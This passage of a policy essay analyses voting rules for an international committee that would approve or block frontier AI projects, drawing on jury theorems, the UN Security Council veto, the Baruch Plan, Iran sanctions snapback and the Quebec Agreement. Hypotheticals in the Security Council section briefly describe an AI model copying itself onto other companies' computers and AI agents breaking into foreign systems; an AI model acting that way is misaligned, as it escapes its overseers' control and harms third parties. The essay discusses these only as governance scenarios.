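Enlarging the committee would help only a little. With the same correlation, a majority vote among an unlimited number of such members would still miss about 25% of dangerous projects, compared with 30% for a single member. Li and Hai also show that if members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad projects than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of a good project than approval with some dissent, because all the members may have made the same mistake.

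The committee could try to make its members' mistakes less alike. *More, better or different?* (2024) suggests choosing jurors with different moral outlooks. For AI, it would probably help more if members ran their own tests, with their own methods and staff. This can only go so far, because *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that independence and competence conflict. Members become better judges partly by studying the same evidence, which also makes them think more alike. If every government used the same AI model to analyse a developer's safety case, the votes of nine delegations could provide no more information than one vote.

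### Voting by interest, fear or calculation

The model also assumes that members vote according to what they believe, but a host government might approve everything its own developers propose, and a rival might object to everything.

Suppose two of the nine members, the host and a close ally, never object, while the other seven judge honestly. Under the three-vote rule, the committee then misses 2.9% of dangerous projects instead of 0.4%, and under the five-vote rule it misses 35%. If two rivals always object instead, the three-vote rule blocks 52% of safe projects, because the rivals need only one honest member to join them, while the five-vote rule blocks 2.6%. A low threshold therefore catches more dangerous projects when the host and its allies never object, but it also lets rivals block more safe ones. No threshold does well against both allies and rivals, so the founders have to guess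 which will be more common.

Fear of blame can also affect votes. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers the advisers who help the US Food and Drug Administration decide whether to approve medicines. An adviser who votes for a drug that turns out to have severe side effects suffers personally for that vote, whether or not it changed the result. In a large committee one vote rarely changes the result, so avoiding blame can matter more to an adviser than getting the decision right. If the same fear raised the AI committee's rate of false objections from 10% to 20%, the three-vote rule would block 26% of safe projects instead of 5.3%. Delegates might instead fear being blamed for blocking a project, if their government would punish them for losing an investment.

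Even members who all want the right decision may not vote as they privately believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which they would probably do only if they had seen good evidence of guilt. A juror with doubts might therefore vote to convict anyway. When enough jurors reason this way, the unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals.

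A member of the AI committee could reason similarly under a one-vote veto. Her objection changes the outcome only if the other eight approve. If they are voting honestly, their approvals divide the odds of danger by 6,561 (3⁸), while her own doubts multiply them by only seven, so she might decide to keep quiet. If every worried member kept quiet half the time, the committee would miss 2% of dangerous projects instead of 0.002%, and would still block 37% of safe ones.

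*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that some people do vote this way. In its laboratory groups of three and six, many subjects under the unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But the individuals' votes matched the theory better than the groups' decisions did. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) finds that honest voting can be stable if the model allows for mistrials or limited discussion among jurors, and that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. An AI committee could also discuss its cases, and it could order more tests and vote again instead of declaring a mistrial. But jurors in this kind of model mostly want the same outcome, whereas a government might mislead the others in discussion to protect its own industry.

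### The unilateralist's curse

If any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if every member wants what is best for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet anyway.

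In a model by Bostrom and his colleagues, each member of a group estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each member has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the action worthwhile. With five members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason to make decisions about dangerous AI collectively, since otherwise the most optimistic developer decides for everybody.

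The same reasoning counts against giving each member a veto. Bostrom and colleagues extend the curse to groups in which anyone can spoil an initiative, and their examples include the vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members. The most pessimistic member then decides, so the one-vote rule blocks 61% of safe projects even though each of the nine members wrongly objects to only one in ten.

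They suggest that anyone with such a veto should imagine being the only objector and consider what everyone else's approval implies about the project. The same adjustment causes trouble in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's juries. The two papers are compatible because adjusting one's vote can reduce the harm from a badly chosen rule, though choosing a better rule is preferable.

The simplest remedy Bostrom and his co-authors propose is a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in their simulations. A majority vote may not work as well for AI. Their model assumes that members' errors are typically the same size for every initiative, so members can easily recognise a very harmful one. If its true value were below zero by three standard deviations of those errors, each member would have only about a 0.1% chance of approving it. But an extremely dangerous AI model might look extremely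 useful until somebody deployed it.

They also doubt that their principle would have done well historically, because lone dissenters were often right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. That may be true of most science, which is a reason for the committee to leave ordinary AI research alone. But history is weaker evidence about projects that could kill everybody, because people can only study mistakes that humanity survived.

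### The cost of reaching agreement

So far, this section has counted only the harm from wrong decisions. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, also counts the effort of reaching a decision. If more members must agree, negotiations take longer, but fewer members have to live with decisions they opposed. Economists call the burden of negotiating "decision costs" and the burden on members who opposed a decision "exploitation costs". The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

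Suppose seven of nine governments must approve a training run, so any three can block it. Members would seldom face a danger that several of them had objected to. But a government whose vote was needed could demand something unrelated to safety in return for its approval, such as a lower tariff or cheap access to the model. If all nine had to approve, any one of them could do this, and a developer might lose months while its government bargained.

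Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find that no major voting system both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. They think quadratic voting could, in theory, do both. Members could buy extra votes at a rising price, with three votes costing nine times as much as one, so those who cared most would have more influence. They concede that the system may be too new for early use. It would also suit a veto committee badly unless each government received the same budget for buying votes, since rich countries could otherwise buy approval for their own projects more easily.

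Governments that can be outvoted will also want the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that those with majority or weighted voting were more likely to have exit clauses than those that decided unanimously. They interpret exit as insurance for weak states. Both MIRI drafts allow members to leave with twelve months' notice, but if a leading AI country left after the committee refused one of its projects, the committee would lose the member whose projects mattered most.

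### Veto players and outdated limits

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. His main result is that adding a veto player can make the existing policy harder to change but never easier, and how much harder depends on what the new player wants.

Suppose three governments must all agree on a compute threshold, and their favourites are 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Each prefers thresholds closer to its favourite, measured in powers of ten. If the current threshold is 10²⁷, all three would gain from any reduction to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Adding a fourth government whose favourite lies between those of the others would not change this, but one that preferred 10²⁷ would block every reduction.

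Extra vetoes make the committee more cautious about single projects under a permission rule, but they also keep its old limits in place while algorithms improve. The committee could therefore require fewer votes to tighten a limit than to loosen it. It could also let the compute threshold fall automatically each year unless members voted to keep it, so that those who wanted no change would have to secure agreement.

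### Time limits, overrides, appeals and defaults

The committee could let any member halt a project for 30 days and require three objections to extend the halt. In the nine-member example, twelve of the 20 safe projects would be delayed each year, for a total of about twelve project-months. If tests during the halt raised each member's chance of recognising a danger to 90% and halved the rate of wrong objections, the committee would miss almost no dangers in the second vote and would block fewer than one safe project in a hundred. This improvement would come entirely from the new evidence, so there would be none if the developer refused to run more tests and the members voted again on the same file.

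A member might repeatedly halt a competitor's project to harass it, so the rules could limit each member to one halt per project unless new evidence appears. The rules must also state whether the project resumes or stays halted if members haven't decided after 30 days.

If seven of nine members can immediately override a veto, it takes three votes to sustain one, so the rule is equivalent to requiring three votes to block a project. An override makes a difference if it comes later, after members have seen more evidence, or if another body decides.

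Appeals can do harm if only developers can bring them. Suppose an appeal panel corrects 80% of false blocks but also wrongly overturns 5% of justified ones. Under the three-vote rule, false blocks would fall from 5.3% to about 1%, but missed dangers would rise from 0.4% to 5.4%. Letting worried members appeal approvals too would make the process less one-sided, but the project would have to stay on hold until the panel decided, or the appeal might come too late.

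On a nine-member committee, requiring three objections to block a project is the same as requiring seven approvals to allow it, but only if everyone votes. If two members stay away, a committee that counts objections in effect treats them as approving everything, and it misses 2.9% of dangers. A committee that counts approvals in effect treats them as objecting to everything, and it blocks 52% of safe projects. The treaty should say how to count an absence, an abstention or a missed deadline. The rule could differ by stage. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so that should wait for a decision, but a small training run could proceed if nobody objected in time.

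### What the founders would need to measure

The committee's own record would help little in choosing the threshold. If it received 20 applications a year and one project in a thousand was dangerous, it would see a dangerous project about once in fifty years. If members recorded their votes before discussing each project, the committee could learn from ordinary cases how often they disagree about safe projects, but it would learn almost nothing about the dangers they miss.

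Measuring members' error rates would require test cases with known answers. Examiners could give members the files of earlier AI models, some with hidden faults planted by researchers, and count how often each member objected. Li and Hai used this approach with their language models. They estimated error rates and correlations from half of the cases, then predicted the losses under each voting rule on the other half. A simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to the loss from each of the two errors reduced this to 52.50, and also allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the threshold to those losses, which requires no information about correlations.

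A small test would not be precise enough. If a member recognised 70 of 100 dangerous cases, the true rate could easily lie between 61% and 79%. Even if all nine members had the same rate and judged independently, the three-vote rule would miss 2.2% of dangers at a rate of 61% and 0.04% at 79%. The planted faults would also be milder than the dangers that matter most, because nobody can safely build a catastrophic model for a test.

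Incident reports and evaluations of current models could help to estimate how common dangerous projects are. Governments would have to negotiate how many false blocks are as bad as one missed danger, because data cannot settle that. They would not need to agree exactly, since a wide range of figures leads to the same voting threshold. If one project in a thousand is dangerous and the members judge as well as those in the example, a government that puts the figure at 3,000 and another that puts it at 40,000 should both want three objections to be required to block a project.

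## Would great powers let themselves be blocked?

The number of votes needed to block a project matters only if the most powerful members accept being outvoted. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have never had to accept this on a question of war and peace, because each can veto a resolution. Governments have twice tried to get around that veto to control nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed an atomic authority whose punishments no country could veto, and the Soviet Union refused. In 2015 the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran on terms that would restore them unless it voted to keep them lifted, and they were restored in 2025.

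### A veto that stops the Council

Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, a Security Council decision that isn't procedural needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. Resolution 2504, for example, passed in 2020 with only one permanent member in favour, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's rules.

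The need for nine votes gives the other members some power too, since any seven can defeat a resolution by abstaining. Two votes on 30 October 2026, when the mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara was about to run out, show how a resolution can fail by veto or for lack of votes. An American draft that would have renewed the mandate with large changes won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft that would have renewed it unchanged got only three votes, with eleven abstentions and the United States against, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The Standard's *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* (2026) calls the American vote a veto as well, but the draft would have failed without it. Both drafts would have kept the mission open, but the Council, which had renewed it for decades, failed to do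 so this time because the members disagreed about the terms.

The great powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts how smaller countries fought it at the 1945 San Francisco conference. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, then tore up his own copy. The conference's four sponsors said nobody could expect them to act on peace and security "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

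The great powers had a serious reason to insist on a veto in the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions and authorise military force, and a majority that used force against a great power might start the kind of war the UN was supposed to prevent. The veto is also almost impossible to remove, because all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

### Whom the veto has protected

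*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. Russia has cast at least two since then and China at least one, bringing the total to at least 323.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Of these, on countries applying to join the UN | Known vetoes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 156 | 51 | 2 |
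| United States | 94 | 7 | 0 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Many recent vetoes in the UN Security Council protected a permanent member or its friends. According to Sievers and Daws's *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, between 2000 and September 2025 the United States vetoed 17 draft resolutions on the Middle East and the Palestinian question, and Russia vetoed 18 on Syria and four on Ukraine. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in defeating a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama. These vetoes prevented the Council from responding but did not stop anyone from fighting.

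The count also misses drafts that never went to a vote because a veto was certain, and drafts that their sponsors weakened to try to avoid one. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Bahrain sought a resolution to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The first version would have authorised military force. After weeks of negotiation, the last version only encouraged countries to coordinate their defensive efforts (Ada Derana, *Russia and China veto UN Security Council vote on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Eleven members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it anyway (Reuters, *China and Russia veto U.N. resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*, 2026).

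Since April 2022, every veto in the UN Security Council has triggered a debate in the General Assembly, where every member has a vote but no veto. The Assembly must meet within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The country that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself. According to Security Council Report, every vetoing country had chosen to speak at these meetings as of early 2026.

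The General Assembly's debates on vetoes make a veto more embarrassing, but they haven't obviously made vetoes rarer. Vetoes defeated seven drafts in 2024, more than in any year since 1986. There might have been even more without the debates, but nobody can tell. The Assembly can also recommend measures when the Security Council is deadlocked. No country has to follow these recommendations, but some have had results. For example, after the Assembly called for a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, the Council of Europe created one.

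### A vote to halt a frontier project

Suppose an American developer is training a model that has started copying itself onto other companies' computers, and several governments want the Security Council to order a halt.

Other states could get a discussion in the Security Council without American consent, because the agenda is a procedural matter that needs only nine votes. The Council took up Iran's nuclear programme this way on 27 October 2026, by eleven votes to two. Russia and China voted against, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), but could not prevent the meeting. Nine members could similarly make the United States answer questions in public.

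They would then have to choose a legal basis for the order. Under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, a country that is a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. The United States might therefore lose its vote, but the Council could only recommend that it stop the project. Under Chapter VII, the Council could order a halt and back it with sanctions, but the duty to abstain doesn't apply. Even under Chapter VI, that duty has largely lapsed. Security Council Report cites eight cases in which members observed it between 1946 and 1951, and a scholar's count of sixteen in which they ignored it between 1952 and 1990.

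The final vote on a binding order might look like this, depending on where the project was:

| Location of the project | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | United States | Britain | Project continues |
| China | 11 | China and Russia | Two elected members | Project continues |
| A country with no ally among the five | 9 | Three elected members | Two permanent members and one elected member | Project must stop |

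These votes are invented, but Russia's is a reasonable guess, since it has joined every veto China has cast since 2007. The Council could order a halt in most of the world, but not in the two countries that lead in frontier AI.

If projects needed permission to go ahead, these vetoes could be used to block them. But China or the United States could veto the resolution that introduced this rule, so both would have to agree once, in advance, to let themselves be blocked.

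### The Baruch Plan

The United States asked the Soviet Union for an agreement of this kind in 1946. That January, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission of the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had a handful.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published by the American government in March 1946, argued that inspectors could not reliably stop countries from turning civilian nuclear plants to military use. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Anyone else found doing such work would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not need to prove intent. Both MIRI drafts also remove the need to prove intent, by presuming that an unauthorised training run is an attempt to build superintelligence.

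President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the commission. Baruch kept the international authority but said on 14 June that violators should face swift and certain penalties, and that no veto should protect them. He wanted to set the veto aside only for atomic energy. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

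Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan of his own. Countries would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In 1947 the Soviet Union added periodic international inspection of atomic plants, but it still rejected international ownership.

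Soviet officials had three main objections to Baruch's plan. They regarded the veto as the foundation of the UN, and expected to lose most votes without it because the United States had more allies. They thought an authority owning mines and power plants would interfere in the Soviet economy. And they objected that foreigners would survey Soviet uranium while the United States still had its bombs.

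The Americans had an equally good objection to Gromyko's plan, since each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union was building its own bombs, and under the plan the Americans would have had to destroy theirs before anybody could check.

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission could only send its recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in June 1948 endorsing the majority's plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

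### Whether the veto clause sank it

Acheson thought Baruch's punishment clause was a mistake. Punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto, so the clause added little protection, and it gave Moscow a strong reason to refuse. If he was right, a more tactful plan might have had a chance.

Many historians doubt that great powers would let themselves be blocked. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway concludes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that the deadlock reflected general distrust between the American and Soviet governments, since neither would take the risks the other demanded.

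Researchers who look to 1946 for lessons about AI are similarly divided. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. In one, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame the plan's failure on the emerging Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

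The timing suggests that Moscow had deeper reasons for rejecting the Baruch Plan than its clause on the veto. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch mentioned the veto, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Gromyko also rejected international ownership, which had been in the plan before Baruch added his clause. But the United States never formally offered the plan without the clause, so nobody can be sure how Moscow would have responded.

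Today's proposals would repeat different parts of this dispute. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a majority overrule the great powers, as Baruch's plan would have. The MIRI agreement wouldn't, but whichever country was behind might object to being kept there, as the Soviet Union did. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see any plan that locks in one country's technological lead as unfair, an objection that applies even more strongly to MacAskill's coalition.

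Zaidi and Dafoe also find it encouraging that, for a few years after Hiroshima, powerful people seriously discussed giving up the atomic monopoly, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. A frightening AI incident might create a similar opportunity, but the one in 1946 ended before the two sides had agreed on anything.

### Sanctions that return by default

By 2015 diplomats had found a way to make a veto bring sanctions back. The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 because of its nuclear programme. Iran then agreed with six powers to limit the programme in return for relief. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, therefore included a procedure that became known as snapback:

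1. A party to the agreement tells the Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep its promises.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return automatically.

A country that wanted to protect Iran now needed nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members. Russia could not protect Iran with its veto, but an American, British or French veto would be enough to restore the sanctions.

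The procedure still depended on other members agreeing that it had been properly triggered. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disputed its right to do so, and most of the world ignored the attempt.

France, Germany and Britain were still parties to the agreement when they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if nobody had a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the existing arrangements by six months and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

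The UN sanctions restored on Iran through the "snapback" process include a freeze on Iranian assets abroad, a ban on arms deals and penalties for developing ballistic missiles, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia and China don't recognise these sanctions. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia calls the snapback illegal and says that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's work on the matter.

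Their refusal has had practical effects. Snapback also revived a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts to investigate violations. The UN secretary-general proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. According to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, the two countries were still opposing efforts to reactivate the committee on 10 September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council. A week later the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven Council members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal.

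The General Assembly held its required debate ten working days later, on 1 October. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused Iran of exporting arms to Russia, Venezuela and African countries, and Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that he promised an American-led panel without saying how it would work. His accusations may be true, but the United States was at war with Iran, and the independent panel that could have checked them had never started work.

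In late October the IAEA still could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared, so the sanctions had not persuaded Iran to give inspectors full access. But the separate effect of the sanctions is almost impossible to measure, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites before the sanctions returned, and a war began in 2026.

### An AI version of snapback

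Governments could write a similar default into an AI treaty. If a member reported that a training run was dangerous, the run would have to stop unless the Council voted to let it continue. The host government could not then use its veto to keep the run going. Governments would have to accept this rule before knowing whose project it would first apply to, which might be easier than agreeing to halt a particular project.

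The 30-day wait in the Iranian case would let a developer complete almost a third of a 100-day training run, so the halt should begin as soon as a member reports the project. Any member could then stop a rival's project for as long as one permanent member supported the halt. Requiring three members to act together, as in the nine-member committee, would prevent most false blocks.

Resolution 2231 had a more basic weakness. Its default restored the sanctions but could not keep the experts at work, because the Council had to approve the panel's members and renew its mandate, and Russia and China could again veto both decisions. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if its inspectors needed a new mandate every year. The treaty should keep their appointments and budget in place until members vote to end them.

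The World Trade Organization made a similar mistake by letting any member block the appointment of appeal judges. A country that loses a trade dispute can't block the ruling, because rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But the United States disliked some of the appeal judges' decisions and refused to approve new judges. By December 2019 too few were left to hear appeals, so a country that lost a case could avoid a final ruling by appealing.

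Expiry dates matter for the same reason. The power to trigger snapback was due to end in October 2025, and the Europeans used it seven weeks before the deadline. Russia and China now cite that deadline when they deny that the sanctions exist. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that a halt already in force continues after the treaty ends.

### When great powers accept limits

Great powers sometimes give up their right to veto a decision. Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231 even though it meant they couldn't veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The alternative was no agreement with Iran, and perhaps a war. Great powers have also obeyed rulings they disliked. The United States lifted tariffs on steel in 2003 and China ended its export quotas on rare earths in 2015, both after losing cases at the WTO.

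The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is another example. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so the same bargain wasn't available. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that either country's superintelligence could kill them all, their position would be much like the superpowers' when they agreed to the treaty.

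A simple calculation shows what they would have to believe. Suppose a government expects a rival's project to cost it *x* and its own project to gain it *y*. If both projects go ahead, it ends up with *y* − *x*. If a treaty stops both, it ends up with zero. But if the rival has a probability *c* of cheating successfully, the government can expect to lose *cx* under the treaty. It should therefore sign if

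(1 − *c*)*x* > *y*.

If *x* is 100 and *y* is 60, the treaty is worth signing only if the chance that the rival cheats is below 40%. A government that is well ahead will usually expect more benefit from its own project and less harm from its rival's, so it has less reason to sign. If it thinks its own project might also escape control, *y* falls, possibly below zero.

Sceptics can reply that none of these examples required great powers to sacrifice much. The snapback sanctions restricted Iran, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five permanent members keep their nuclear weapons. Steel tariffs and export quotas matter to particular industries, but no government thinks its survival depends on them. It is much harder to find a great power that abandoned a technology it considered decisive because other countries outvoted it, and the nearest historical test, the Baruch Plan, failed.

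That reply seems right about the past, though it rests on few cases. No great power has yet faced a technology that its own leaders believed would probably kill them no matter who built it; atomic bombs threatened the builder's enemies first. The cases the sceptics cite are therefore a good guide as long as leaders see AI mainly as a source of power, but would be a poor one if leaders came to believe that AI would probably kill them too.

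A government can sign a treaty and later block the inspectors, so a signature would not settle whether a great power would let itself be blocked. It would be better evidence if a great power stopped an important project that it wanted to continue, after a refusal it had no power to overrule. Governments could try this on a small scale first. The United States and China might agree that any developer whose AI agents broke into foreign computers must pause the project for fourteen days, unless both governments agreed to an earlier restart. Obeying would delay the project by two weeks at most, so it would be only weak evidence that either country would give up a superintelligence. Refusing even that would be much stronger evidence that neither would accept a veto committee.

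## What arms-control bodies have been able to stop

None of the main arms-control arrangements since 1943 provides a clear case of a great power stopping an important weapons project because an international body refused it permission. Such a case would be strong evidence that a veto committee can work. The arrangements have been more successful at stopping exports and holding back weaker countries.

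Five arms-control agreements and bodies gave somebody a right to refuse, or to inspect over a government's objections. The Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime deal, made American use of the atomic bomb depend on British consent. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) let each Western ally block the others' sales of sensitive goods to communist countries. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can find that a country has broken its promises about nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both provide for inspections of suspicious sites, but the first requires a vote to block an inspection and the second requires a vote to approve one.

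| Arrangement | What members can or could block | Votes needed | If members don't agree | What it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | Use of the atomic bomb against third countries | Either government could refuse | No use | Nothing |
| CoCom, 1950–94 | Sales of listed goods to communist countries | Any member could refuse | No sale | Many sales that exporters declared honestly |
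| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 (CoCom's successor) | Changes to the common export lists | Any member can refuse | The lists stay the same | No sales directly |
| IAEA board | Nothing directly; it reports violations to the Security Council | Majority of those voting | No finding | No programme by its own order |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | An inspection that another member has requested | 31 of 41 to stop it | The inspection goes ahead | Nobody is known to have requested one |
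| Test Ban Treaty | An inspection that another member has requested | 30 of 51 to approve it | No inspection | The treaty is not in force |

### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 to pool American and British work on the atomic bomb. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against third parties or give them information about it without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would plan the work, divide scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. The text gave the committee no voting rule and put it under the governments' control, so the veto belonged to the president and the prime minister.

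On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that the British government concurred in using the atomic bomb against Japan, and the committee took note (Bundy and Makins, 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). According to Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, Wilson had warned London in April that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill then discussed the proper form of consent with Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, and initialled the text on 1 July. Britain's blanket consent, given twelve days before the first test explosion, covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further targets the Americans might have chosen.

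Britain's official historians thought the country was too weak to refuse to agree to the bomb's use. Hymans replies that this overlooks a disagreement inside the government. Anderson, Lord Cherwell (the science adviser) and Lord Halifax (the ambassador in Washington) all had reservations about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation. Halifax went to the American secretary of war on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill refused to inform the full Cabinet or the military chiefs about the project. When Anderson asked him to let more people know, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister days before the bombs fell, later said he had known nothing about the weapon.

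Nobody can know whether a British refusal would have stopped the atomic bombing of Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had written in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan after "mature consideration", but hardly anyone in London was in a position to consider refusing. If one leader can cast a veto in secret, how carefully it is used depends on that leader alone. A government with a seat on an AI committee could reduce this danger by requiring its delegate to consult a technical agency, or a few members of its legislature, before approving a project.

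The veto over sharing information also failed, because spies passed on secrets without consent. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Ord concludes that key ideas in AI would also leak, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

### How Britain lost its veto

Britain's veto lasted less than three years after the war. Members of Congress were unhappy to learn that Roosevelt had granted it. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a meeting at which Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper raised the matter while discussing how the atomic agreements with Britain related to long-term American aid to Europe. Britain needed that aid, which probably made the veto harder to keep.

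On 7 January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a "modus vivendi", an informal arrangement that didn't need the Senate's approval. It doesn't mention using the bomb. According to an American staff study, The President and the Bomb (1952), it cancelled all earlier atomic agreements with certain exceptions, which didn't include the clause requiring consent to use the bomb. Two weeks later Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone.

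Britain also gave up uranium. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, says Britain had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons and the Cabinet had told its negotiators not to ship a single pound. The negotiators eventually agreed to part with most of it and to let the United States take everything the Belgian Congo produced for the next two years. In return, Britain got an exchange of information that Lovett considered heavily weighted in America's favour.

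Britain's uranium probably gave it more bargaining power than its veto did. Arneson explains in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the two countries had been splitting new ore equally since 1946. Britain was accumulating far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. Washington had to negotiate for the ore, but it could have ignored the veto in an emergency, and after 1948 the veto no longer applied.

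Harry Truman briefly seemed to restore part of the British right. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Attlee flew to Washington because he feared that the United States might use the bomb against China. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Truman said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. He refused to put this in writing, on the grounds that if a man's word was no good, writing it down wouldn't make it better. American officials then left the promise out of their official account and persuaded the British to delete it from the minutes the two governments exchanged, though the British kept a record of it in their own files.

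The allies in MacAskill's coalition would face a similar problem. They might get a veto while the United States needed their chipmaking equipment, then lose the veto once American firms could make that equipment themselves. A published treaty, ratified by Congress, would be harder to cancel than Roosevelt's secret promise. The veto would be safer still if the allies kept control of something the project needed for as long as the veto was supposed to last.

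### CoCom and the sale of sensitive goods

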